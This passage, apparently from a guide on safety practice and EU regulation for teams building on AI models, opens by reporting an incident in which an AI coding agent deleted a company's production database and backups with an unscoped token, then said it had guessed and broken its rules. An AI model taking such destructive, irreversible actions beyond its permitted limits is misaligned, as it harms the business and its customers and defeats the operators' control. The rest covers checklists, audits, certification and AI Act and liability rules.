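PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to the hosting company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In its public monitor of AI incidents, the OECD classifies the case as one in which harm occurred (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

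When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed and had broken its rules. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of an error whether or not the account is true. The reply does show that written rules can guarantee little. The rule the agent quoted banned "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a system that stores versions of code, so the rule, read literally, does not cover a request to a hosting company.

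Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because the narrower tokens he describes limit access to one workspace, project or environment, and he mentions none that could manage web addresses but not delete storage. If the addresses belonged to the live system, a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete its database.

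Better monitoring would not have prevented the loss. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was long finished by then. PocketOS could have prevented this deletion by running the agent on a machine that held no credentials for the live system, but that depends on finding every forgotten token. A daily backup with a different company would have cut the loss from three months of bookings to one day's.

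A delay before permanent deletion would have mattered most. Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once. With the same delay on both routes, Crane could have undone the deletion that afternoon, regardless of the token's permissions or the agent's instructions. Railway added the delay to requests sent by programs within days.

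## Making guidance part of a team's routine

A team that followed all the advice on choosing, adapting, testing and monitoring a model would have dozens of tasks to remember, many due when it is busy with other work. Written guidance changes daily work only if someone has the time to follow it and the authority to act on the results. Research on companies suggests many teams lack both.

### What 161 studies found

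The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues. It covers "responsible AI", which includes fairness, transparency and privacy as well as safety. The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched databases and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, which left 161 papers published between 2019 and August 2025.

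Studies from before 2023 found that a company usually tested for unfair treatment because one employee cared about it or because of a public embarrassment. Later studies describe more organised work, with in-house test procedures and specialist jobs, and some employers now count good documentation in performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

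Even so, more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work low priority compared with other AI development. Few people are assigned to it, and they often have to meet deadlines set by product teams. Startups have more trouble than large companies. The figure counts papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't measure what share of companies have it. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

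A bigger limitation is that only two of the papers report controlled experiments. Interviews can explain why an engineer ignored a checklist, but they cannot show that using a checklist made a product safer. The case for any organisational measure therefore rests mostly on what employees say and on how plausible it is that the measure would work.

### Fitting a checklist to the work

A checklist ties a task to a fixed moment, so nobody has to remember it. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 people from 12 technology companies. After 14 interviews, they held workshops in which participants marked which items on a draft checklist would be easy or hard for their teams. The draft covered six stages of development, with six to 14 items for each.

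Participants felt strongly that a checklist must fit the way their team already works. Most could name "pause points", moments when the team stops anyway. For example, the invented firm stops after fine-tuning to decide whether to keep the new model, which is a natural time to read the new failures. Participants also wanted examples to copy, and one liked privacy forms that come with a row or two already filled in.

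After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists and that airlines seldom adapted them. When a checklist did not fit their work, pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several together, and missed critical actions.

Adapting a checklist takes work of its own. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 people from seven organisations to adapt the fairness checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud. Participants generally expected a project or product manager to take charge. One participant's team discussed its ethics checklist at a half-day meeting at the start of each project. Another participant loved the question about whom a system gives power to or takes power from, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it.

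The published list has other items that a team must turn into tasks. Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that considering each group of users separately may hide harm to people who belong to several groups. The invented firm's assistant might do well with customers over 80 and with customers who write in Turkish, but badly with Turkish speakers over 80. An engineer can't act on the warning directly, but can add 30 test messages from such customers and have the pharmacist grade the answers.

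Some participants wanted to add the fairness questions to their company's privacy review, because staff were tired of reviews. This saves a meeting, but the reviewers may then treat every problem as a privacy problem. Copying a checklist from an earlier project is also risky. The 2024 paper describes a team that reused a documentation template for a dataset it thought was similar, but the template lacked sections that turned out to be crucial.

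### When a checklist becomes box-ticking

Critics and many practitioners worry that people tick the boxes on a checklist and change nothing. One participant in the 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues recalled that people who completed a security checklist wrongly thought they were safe. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem with fairness software. Some users ran all the measurements it offered without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

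The wording of an item can make this easier. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card with boxes for specific actions, such as "Regression testing for safety degradation performed". This before-and-after test is better evidence than a general promise that the model is safe, but a team could tick the box after trying ten prompts. If the item also asked for the saved answers from before and after the change, a colleague could see how thorough the testing was.

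Checklists have prompted real changes when an unfinished item could hold up a release. A participant in the 2020 study said that teams used to ship products despite accessibility problems but now delay the release. The accessibility checklist made the requirement clear even if only one person asked for the review. Support from senior managers also helped. Another participant struggled to get attention for ethics until the chief technology officer told staff to think about it.

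A checklist can also start a discussion that the team can refer to later. At the start of a project, one health consultancy in the 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues discussed whether its model should include race and gender. When the question came up again, the team could point to its earlier reasoning that it needed the data to measure unequal effects. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

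These accounts show that checklists can change what people do and say, but not how much harm the changes prevented. They also come from organisations where at least some people wanted the checklist to work, and a participant in the 2024 study doubted that it would help a team that did not use it in good faith.

Opinions differ on whether checklist items should contain numbers. The fairness checklist has no pass marks, partly because participants thought teams would game them. Leaving them out makes sense for fairness, since people disagree about what it means, but makes less sense for a requirement such as never showing one customer another's order, where a single failure is clearly wrong. The invented firm should use numbers for requirements like this and discussion for the rest.

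### Who can delay a release

Safety work is easy to neglect when nobody is responsible for it. Of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 volunteered to do responsible AI work outside their official jobs. The study found that work "falls through the cracks" when roles are uncertain. Some participants in the 2020 checklist study worried that raising problems would harm their careers, and one felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel".

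Naming an owner deals with the first problem, but an owner without authority can only raise concerns. In the 2024 study, participants were unsure who could decide whether a project should go ahead after a bad result. Several wanted a specialist to approve completed checklist items, but most had nobody with enough expertise. Giving the decision to a specialist could also lead everyone else to treat the checklist as busywork.

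The owner's incentives also matter, because a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to accept weak evidence. The invented firm could require both the product lead and the pharmacist to sign off on each release, so that either could delay it. The pharmacist has no launch target, but she is not fully independent because the firm pays her. Paying her for her hours regardless of what she decides would reduce the pressure on her.

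Under this arrangement, a cautious signatory can block a useful product for weeks. The firm should therefore require anyone who refuses to sign to name the failed requirement and the evidence that would change the decision. Nobody has shown which arrangement works best in a very small company, and Deng and colleagues call ownership in startups an open question.

### Access to legal and domain experts

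Experts can answer questions that a checklist can't. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues takes questions about sensitive customer data to the legal or compliance team and stops if they say no. This works because the developer knows whom to ask and accepts the answer. It would work less well if the developer asked the day before release, when the only choices are to approve the product or miss the deadline.

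Many teams can't get this help. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, teams wanted domain experts to help evaluate their models but couldn't arrange it because of conflicting schedules and too little money. All the healthcare studies in the review reported that privacy and compliance rules made it hard to share data with clinicians. The invented firm can avoid part of this problem if the test conversations it shows its pharmacist contain no real customer's details.

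Advice can also protect the company more than its customers. Another developer in the study by Gao and colleagues described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. A lawyer might approve a line telling customers not to rely on the assistant, and the firm might then feel less need to correct the assistant's answers. The firm should ask the lawyer what the law allows and separately ask the pharmacist what could hurt someone.

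Regular advice costs much more than advice before launch. The pharmacist's daily sample of 50 answers, at one minute each, takes about 300 hours a year. The firm needs to include the cost of those hours in the price it charges the pharmacy chain, or the sampling will probably stop the first time money is short.

### Training on the job

More than 120 papers in the review also report that practitioners lack expertise or training, even when responsible AI is part of their job. Deng and colleagues recommend regular training for each role instead of a single course for new staff. The studies they reviewed also support mentoring and learning from colleagues, which let people practise on their own product. However, a team with no expert may only pass on its bad habits.

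Stories about real failures may hold people's attention better than a list of risks. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) compared practitioners who received memorable stories about harm with a baseline group. Some participants worked at companies with compulsory reviews and saw the task as a burden. Those in the baseline group named only superficial harms, and one asked whether the exercise was over. Some of those who received the stories noticed gaps in their own work and named actions they planned to take. The groups were too small for statistical conclusions, and participants may not have followed through on their plans.

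The method is still worth trying because it takes little time. Once a month, the hypothetical firm could spend 20 minutes discussing one incident and whether its own product could fail in the same way. The session is useful only if someone leaves with a task. For the PocketOS case, that task would be to find and remove forgotten access tokens.

Adapting a checklist can also be a form of training. A participant in the 2024 study said the main benefit of following one was the awareness people gained after completing it a few times. If this is right, the firm's engineers should help write the list instead of getting a finished one from the product lead.

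### Internal audit

In an internal audit, someone who did not do the work compares the team's records with what the team did. Expecting an audit can be enough to improve record-keeping. A developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues said the company's audit requires clear documentation of how the team chose its model and reduced risks.

But an audit can end up checking only whether people signed off. Deng and colleagues compare this danger to the history of anti-discrimination law, citing Lauren Edelman's research. Companies responded to vague legal duties by setting up procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of good conduct even when the companies had not changed their practices. The review also found that few companies have boards to review their AI systems, and that these boards often lack clear authority or resources.

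A better audit repeats some of the work. If the data engineer has recorded that a colleague read 300 old chats and found no personal data, the auditor could read 20 other chats. If the colleague had skipped the job and 10% of the chats still contained personal data, the auditor would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. A sample of 20 is enough to catch skipped work like this, but too small to reliably detect personal data that remains in only a few chats.

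In a firm of six, the auditor is also a friend of the person who did the work. A monthly check by a colleague is still better than none, and the pharmacy chain could send its own auditor once a year.

### An evolving checklist and automated certification

All these measures leave each company to write its own rules. Gao and colleagues propose a shared checklist that lists specific actions for different safety concerns at each stage of development. Researchers and policymakers would develop it and link it to the most effective current methods. The checklist would be most useful to small companies and open-source projects, which often have no safety rules of their own.

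Publishing such a list would not be enough. Gao and colleagues point to earlier research in which downstream developers could not easily find or use existing ethics checklists such as Deon. The list would need short items, examples and a way to remove items that do not apply. It would also need to work for a team that starts with a finished model and cannot control the original training data.

Their second proposal is "lightweight, tiered, and automated" certification. Policy bodies would set up a system to test products against safety requirements, possibly taken from the checklist, and each certificate would show the level the product had reached. Gao and colleagues compare this with ISO/IEC 15408, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its levels run from EAL1, for products that have passed functional tests, to EAL7, for those with a formally verified and tested design.

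Those levels describe how much confidence an evaluation gives that a product's main features work reliably, not how much harm the product could do. A product could earn a high level by passing a thorough test of a weak requirement, so an AI certificate would have to state the requirement as well as the level.

Automated tests would suit some requirements much better than others. A program can check whether one customer can reach another's orders, but it cannot easily check whether a new warning makes sense to a frightened parent. The certifying body would also have to keep writing new questions, since developers would learn the old ones. The certificate would apply only to the tested version, which a product team might change the next day.

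### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

An organisation can already have its AI management system certified under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but this does not certify the safety of its products. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to direct its work. According to *Information technology*, iTeh's catalogue entry for the standard, an organisation has to define the system's scope, commit its senior managers to it, assign responsibilities, and assess risks and impacts. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, says the standard applies to organisations of any size that develop, deploy or rely heavily on AI.

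DQS, which sells certification, describes the process in *ISO 42001 Explained*. An accredited certifier audits the management system in two stages, issues a certificate if the system meets the standard, and then returns periodically. The certifier does not design the system it audits. Another standard, described in iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets requirements for certifiers, including competence and impartiality.

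| | Proposal by Gao and colleagues | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | A product | An organisation's management system |
| Method | Automated tests | A two-stage audit, then periodic checks |
| Result | A level for specific safety requirements | A certificate that the system meets the standard |
| Main blind spot | Whether the company will handle the next failure well | Whether a particular product gives safe answers |
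| Status | An idea that nobody has tested | In use |

AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* also distinguishes organisational practices from the safety of individual products. The invented firm could be certified for its careful procedures and still run an assistant that recommends ibuprofen to a customer on warfarin, so a buyer who sees the certificate should still ask for the product's test results.

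The standard is still useful because even good test results don't show who will respond to complaints. Gao and colleagues argue that companies could have avoided or reduced some harms, such as layoffs based only on an AI system's output, by following the standard's requirements for human oversight. This is plausible, but a certificate does not guarantee that employees follow the procedures between audits.

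### Who would pay, update and check

A shared checklist would cost little per firm. Two full-time editors maintaining it for 1,000 small firms would spend about 440 working days a year on it, or less than half a day per firm. But voluntary contributions might not cover the cost, because each firm would benefit without paying. A public body could fund the checklist, or the upstream developers whose models the firms use could do so. Upstream developers know the models best, but they would have a reason to write a list that leaves most of the work to others.

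The editors would also have to decide how often to change the list. A team can't follow rules that change every week, but a yearly edition could miss a new kind of attack for months. Dated editions with occasional urgent additions seem a reasonable compromise. Users should be able to report items that wasted their time, because a list that only grows will soon be too long to use.

Certification is a harder problem because a certifier paid by developers has a reason to keep them happy. Deng and colleagues warn that evaluations are not truly independent when a company commissions them and controls the terms. Buyers have better incentives, since the pharmacy chain would suffer if the assistant harmed a customer. But a chain that buys one assistant may not want to pay for tests that benefit every other buyer. Public funding would avoid both problems, though the public body would still need someone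 to check its test software and hear appeals.

The checklist should come before certification, because a poor certificate can persuade customers to trust a dangerous product, which is worse than the time wasted on a poor checklist. Certification could start with a narrow claim that a machine can check, such as that a product keeps customers' records separate, and expand only if certified products have fewer failures.

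### A one-page checklist for the six-person firm

The invented firm could write its own checklist without waiting for any of this. The checklist would have one row for each stage, with answers to the four questions that make a guideline actionable.

| Stage and moment | Action | Owner | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and model selection: before committing to a model | Find a test result for every unacceptable outcome, or mark it "untested" | Product lead | A list with no blank entries, signed by the pharmacy chain |
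| Data preparation: before fine-tuning | Remove personal data from the old chats | Data engineer | A colleague's record of 300 random chats with no personal data in them |
| Adaptation: after each change | Run the 500 safety prompts again and compare the answers with the last accepted version | Engineer | Both sets of answers, with the pharmacist's note on every new failure |
| Evaluation: before each release | Run the release test on the exact version that customers will get | Product lead | Results beside limits dated before the test, with signatures from the product lead and the pharmacist |
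| Deployment and monitoring: every day | Read 50 random answers about medicines | Pharmacist | A dated log of the failures and what the firm did about each one |

The list leaves out many necessary tasks. For instance, it has no row for testing whether one customer can see another's orders, because a program can run that test whenever the code changes and block the release if it fails. People should focus on work that needs judgement. The firm should also keep its incident instructions on a separate page, since nobody will search a development checklist during an emergency, such as the assistant showing customers other people's prescriptions.

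Each owner needs a deputy for holidays and illness. After three months, the firm should review what the checks in each row have found. If a row has never led to a change, the problem it covers may no longer occur, or its owner may be filling it in without doing the work. The monthly audit can help the firm tell which.

A larger company would keep the same five rows for each product and add people who do not report to the product's manager. One of them would approve releases, and the release software would block any version without that approval. Product managers could adapt a common checklist, but would have to give a written reason for removing an item. The company would also name legal and domain experts who must reply within a set time, and would train engineers, managers and support staff separately. It might seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification if its customers asked for it.

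The company could also learn from its audits in a way that a six-person firm cannot. If its auditors repeated one item for each of its 40 products every quarter, they would make 160 checks a year. If teams kept failing the same item, the company could find out whether the instruction was unclear, the deadline was too short or the owners lacked the skill, and correct the cause for all 40 products at once.

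## Legal duties and proposals for regulating downstream developers

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on AI products. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026 to postpone the strictest rules, ease some duties for smaller companies and add a prohibition.

The Act separates models from systems. Its term "general-purpose AI model" means roughly the same as "foundation model". An AI system is what people actually use, such as a chat assistant with its instructions, documents and filters. A provider places a model or system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its work. A downstream developer has three questions to answer:

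| Question | What decides it | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the team become the provider of a general-purpose model? | The size of its modification | Document the modification | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Is it the provider of an AI system? | Whether it supplies the system, or puts it into service, under its own name | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | August 2026 |
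| Is it the provider of a high-risk system? | The system's purpose, and who rebranded or changed it | Manage risks, keep technical documentation, ensure human oversight and show that the system complies | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The answers are independent of each other, so a firm may fall far short of the first threshold and still have all the duties in the last row.

### When changing a model makes a team its provider

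Fine-tuning a model does not normally make a team the provider of a new one. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, set the threshold at modifications that use more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

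Engineers often estimate the computation used in training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose that the upstream developer trained the invented firm's 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

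One-third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The firm's 40,000 old chats might contain 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, and five passes over them would make 100 million:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The firm therefore used about 1/50,000 of the threshold amount of computation. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the guideline depends on whether the team trained on more than a third as many tokens as the upstream developer. To reach 5 trillion tokens, the firm would have to train on its chats 250,000 times. LoRA needs somewhat less computation than the formula estimates, so the firm is even further below the threshold.

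Some upstream developers do not disclose how much computation they used. If a team cannot find or estimate the figure, the guidelines use a fixed amount instead, which for most models is one-third of 10²³ operations. The firm's computation would still be almost 7,000 times smaller than that.

Very few downstream developers will cross the threshold, and those that do have to document only their own changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

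### Whether computing power tracks risk

Williams and colleagues want any rule for deciding which downstream developers to regulate to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. The one-third guideline is easy to measure and not too broad, but it is a poor proxy for risk.

Changes that need little computation can make a model much more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques that developers apply after the original training, such as better prompting, tool use and fine-tuning. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Some involve no training, but they can still add danger. Connecting a model to a payment system, for example, is probably more dangerous than fine-tuning it on a million recipes.

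Safety can also deteriorate after very little training, as the experiments with 100 harmless examples showed. If each example had 300 tokens and the model went through them three times, the training would amount to less than one 50-millionth of the threshold. By contrast, a company that trained the hypothetical firm's model on another 6 trillion tokens in smaller European languages would cross the threshold, even if the resulting model were safer for speakers of those languages.

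The guideline is better suited to the narrower question of when a modified model differs enough from the original to need its own documentation. The result is not evidence that the modified model is safe or unsafe.

### When a builder is the provider of a system

The provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and then supplies it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. This applies whether or not they charge for the system or trained the model, so a team that only writes instructions for a hosted model can be a provider.

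If the invented firm sells the assistant under its own brand, the firm is the provider and the pharmacy chain is the deployer. If the chain commissioned the assistant and customers see only the chain's name, the chain may be the provider. The two companies should agree in writing before the launch which of them is the provider, because otherwise each may assume the other is handling the legal duties.

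The provider must design the assistant so that customers know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. It must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Both duties began on 2 August 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian communications regulator, explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

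A line reading "You are chatting with an AI" can meet the first duty but not the second. If the upstream developer hosts the model, it may add machine-readable marks itself. If the firm downloads the weights, it has to find its own method. One common method slightly changes the model's word choices to leave a statistical pattern, but a reply about opening hours is too short for the pattern to be detected reliably.

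Providers and deployers must also support their staff in learning about AI, but since the amendment they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

For teams that work with images, the new prohibition is more important. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists it as the ninth banned practice, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if that is the system's purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A small team that builds a photo-editing app on an open-weight image model could break the law by shipping it without filters.

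The amendment helps that team more than most legal texts do because its introductory notes list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report misuse. The notes do not specify an adequate failure rate, so the team still has to set its own limit and keep evidence for it.

### What upstream developers owe the teams that build on their models

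Providers of general-purpose models have to give documentation to companies that integrate the models into AI systems, without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission, it must cover:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses;
- its architecture, parameters, and input and output formats;
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected it.

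The provider also has to keep the documentation up to date. This gives a team a legal basis for asking some of the questions that model cards leave unanswered. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider is exempt from this duty if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and usage, and makes no money from access. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, about 14 times as many as the invented firm's model used. If the firm's model has a fully open licence, its publisher must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but it does not have to give the firm integration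 documents. A model whose licence restricts who may use it may not qualify for the exemption, in which case the provider would have to give the documentation to teams that build on it.

Even complete documentation would not spare the firm its own tests.

### How a product becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve one of the purposes listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU safety law covers and that needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

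The first company to supply such a system is its provider, but others can take over that role. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the current text, sets out three ways in which this happens:

- **Rebranding.** A company puts its name on an existing high-risk system. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** A company changes a high-risk system in a way that the original assessment did not foresee. The change either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered.
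- **A new purpose.** A company takes a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, and gives it a purpose that is.

The last route requires no technical change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. The tool's purpose makes that company the provider of a high-risk system. If the pharmacy chain began using the hypothetical assistant to sort applications for shop jobs, whoever made that decision could also become the provider of a high-risk system.

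Other cases are much less clear. Schnurr imagines personnel staff who still rank candidates themselves but use a general AI assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. If that counts as a new purpose, many ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk systems. If it does not, a company could avoid becoming a provider by having software do most of the ranking and a person merely approve the result.

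Substantial modification is just as hard to define. A retailer that extends a hiring tool to internal promotions and adds video analysis has probably modified it substantially. Schnurr is less sure about a retailer that only lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, or a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count, so providers have a reason to describe future updates broadly. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether small updates have added up to a substantial change, though he warns of the extra work. The paper comes from a think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the series, but this proposal would not obviously serve their interests.

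When a new provider takes over, the original one must cooperate. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A downstream team would ask for much the same things anyway. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious upstream developer has good reason to include that in its terms.

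A separate rule may limit this opt-out. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, now expressly including AI models, must agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs. Schnurr noted before the amendment that this rule has no matching opt-out and that it was unclear how the two rules fit together. The final text made breaches of either rule punishable by fines but did not resolve the conflict. Publishers of free and open-source tools are exempt from signing such agreements, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this will work when thousands of small firms have downloaded a model from a publisher that does not know who they are.

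The invented assistant serves none of the listed purposes as long as it only handles orders and quotes leaflets. The greater legal risk is medical device law, which already applies. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to guide an individual patient's treatment, and much of this software needs an outside assessment. If the firm advertised the assistant as a way to find the right dose, the assistant might need that assessment now and fall under the AI Act's high-risk duties later. Sending dose questions to a pharmacist also makes the assistant less likely to count as a medical device. The firm should get a lawyer's opinion before it changes either the feature or the advertising.

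### Later deadlines and late standards

The high-risk rules for the listed purposes were due to start in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that existing safety law covers now start on 2 August 2028. According to the amendment, the dates changed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule.

Standards matter a great deal to small teams because the Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy is hard to act on by itself. A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can turn this requirement into specific steps, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Without one, each firm has to decide what "appropriate" means, and the regulator may disagree.

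Guidance has been late too. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that they were due in February. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring products after release. That could leave companies three months to use the template before the first high-risk rules apply.

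The Commission originally proposed to start the rules only once standards and guidance were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which makes planning easier but means the duties will start even if the standards are late again. A team whose product may be high-risk should therefore start preparing before the standards arrive. Test results, version records and incident logs will be useful whatever the standards require.

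Under the transition rules, the new requirements apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The significant-change rule spares companies from reworking old products, but it also discourages them from improving weak designs, since doing so could trigger all the new duties at once.

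### Three options for regulating people who modify models

The EU's approach is one of several possible ones. Williams and colleagues, who wrote in March 2025 with the EU and the UK in mind, compare three:

| Option | What it could involve | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Registration, testing, added safeguards, incident reports | The regulator can act directly against whoever made the dangerous change | Thousands of very different firms; high costs for small ones; some cannot see enough of the model to judge the risk |
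| Regulate upstream developers | Customer checks, monitoring, limits on fine-tuning, safety margins for likely modifications | Fewer and richer companies to supervise; many already do some of this | Nobody can predict every modification; much of it is impractical for open weights; companies may simply forbid useful changes |
| Add no new rules, but clarify liability and publish guidance | Court claims after harm; voluntary good practice | No new regime; liability can cover dangers that nobody foresaw | Victims struggle to prove fault; the law develops slowly; firms can ignore guidance |

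Regulating upstream developers could harm privacy, because a host might have to store customers' conversations for long periods to detect dangerous modifications. If the customer were a pharmacy, the host would be keeping records of people's illnesses. This approach could also leave a loophole, since an upstream developer barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do it. Upstream developers can already cut off customers under their usage policies, but a regulator would have no say in whether they did.

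Williams and colleagues recommend that governments combine the options in stages. Governments should publish voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers now. When they regulate upstream developers, they should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should also watch for harm from modified models and regulate downstream developers only if the other measures prove insufficient.

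They sketch a form of such regulation that would apply only to someone who modifies a model the law already covers. That person would have duties after knowingly making a significant change to the model's safeguards, or if there were other reasons to believe the change could create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer or heavy use of computing power. The person would have to register and then show either that the risk was acceptable or that new safeguards had dealt with it.

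This is better targeted than a computing limit alone, but the word "knowingly" would reward firms for not testing. Suppose two firms fine-tune the same model and both accidentally weaken its safeguards. One retests the model, discovers the damage and now has legal duties if it releases the model anyway. The other never tests, so it can truthfully say it did not know. A legislator could avoid this by also covering developers who would have found the damage with a standard before-and-after test.

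Waiting for evidence of harm is also difficult. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, and suggest that this may be because the link is hard to prove and news reports seldom mention whether anyone had modified the model. If nobody records such cases, governments could wait for evidence that never arrives. Simple registration or incident reporting would produce some evidence and cost much less than compulsory safety testing.

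The proposal also covers only modifications that create unacceptable risks, and its examples include fine-tuning on material about chemical or biological weapons. It would probably not cover an assistant that gives dangerous advice about painkillers, leaving such cases to product safety law and liability.

### What aviation does differently

Aviation regulators have long regulated companies that modify other companies' products. In Europe and the United States, a company that wants to make a major change to another manufacturer's aircraft design, such as fitting a new engine type, generally needs a supplemental type certificate. It must show that the changed parts and whatever they affect still meet the safety rules, but it does not have to recertify the whole aircraft. Minor changes go through a simpler process.

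An aircraft change is classed as major or minor by its effect on things such as strength, reliability and handling, not by the amount of work involved. A small change to a flight control can need more scrutiny than replacing all the seat covers. A similar rule for AI would classify changes primarily by how they could affect users, so adding a payment tool would be treated as more serious than a long training run on recipes.

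The comparison with aircraft is imperfect. An aircraft has an approved design to compare the new version with, and its manufacturer has tested it against detailed requirements. Schnurr observes that general-purpose AI systems usually have no such baseline, because nobody has assessed them for a defined purpose. A downstream team can create a small baseline by testing the model before and after modifying it, but regulators could not easily compare results between firms unless the firms used some of the same prompts.

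### Liability when a product hurts someone

Harmed customers usually care more about who has to compensate them than about who was the provider under the AI Act. The EU's new directive on liability for defective products, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

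Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. These powers partly answer the objection that victims cannot see inside the technology.

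Several of the rules affect teams that build on other companies' models:

- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as the manufacturer of the modified product.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a hosted model's developer is not automatically in the clear.
- The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that somebody supplies outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.
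- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

A firm that downloads its model from a non-commercial research group might have to pay for a fault it inherited with the model. A disclaimer under the chat window would not prevent this, although a clear warning might affect whether a court considers the product defective. The firm should carry insurance and keep its release records, since it may have to produce them.

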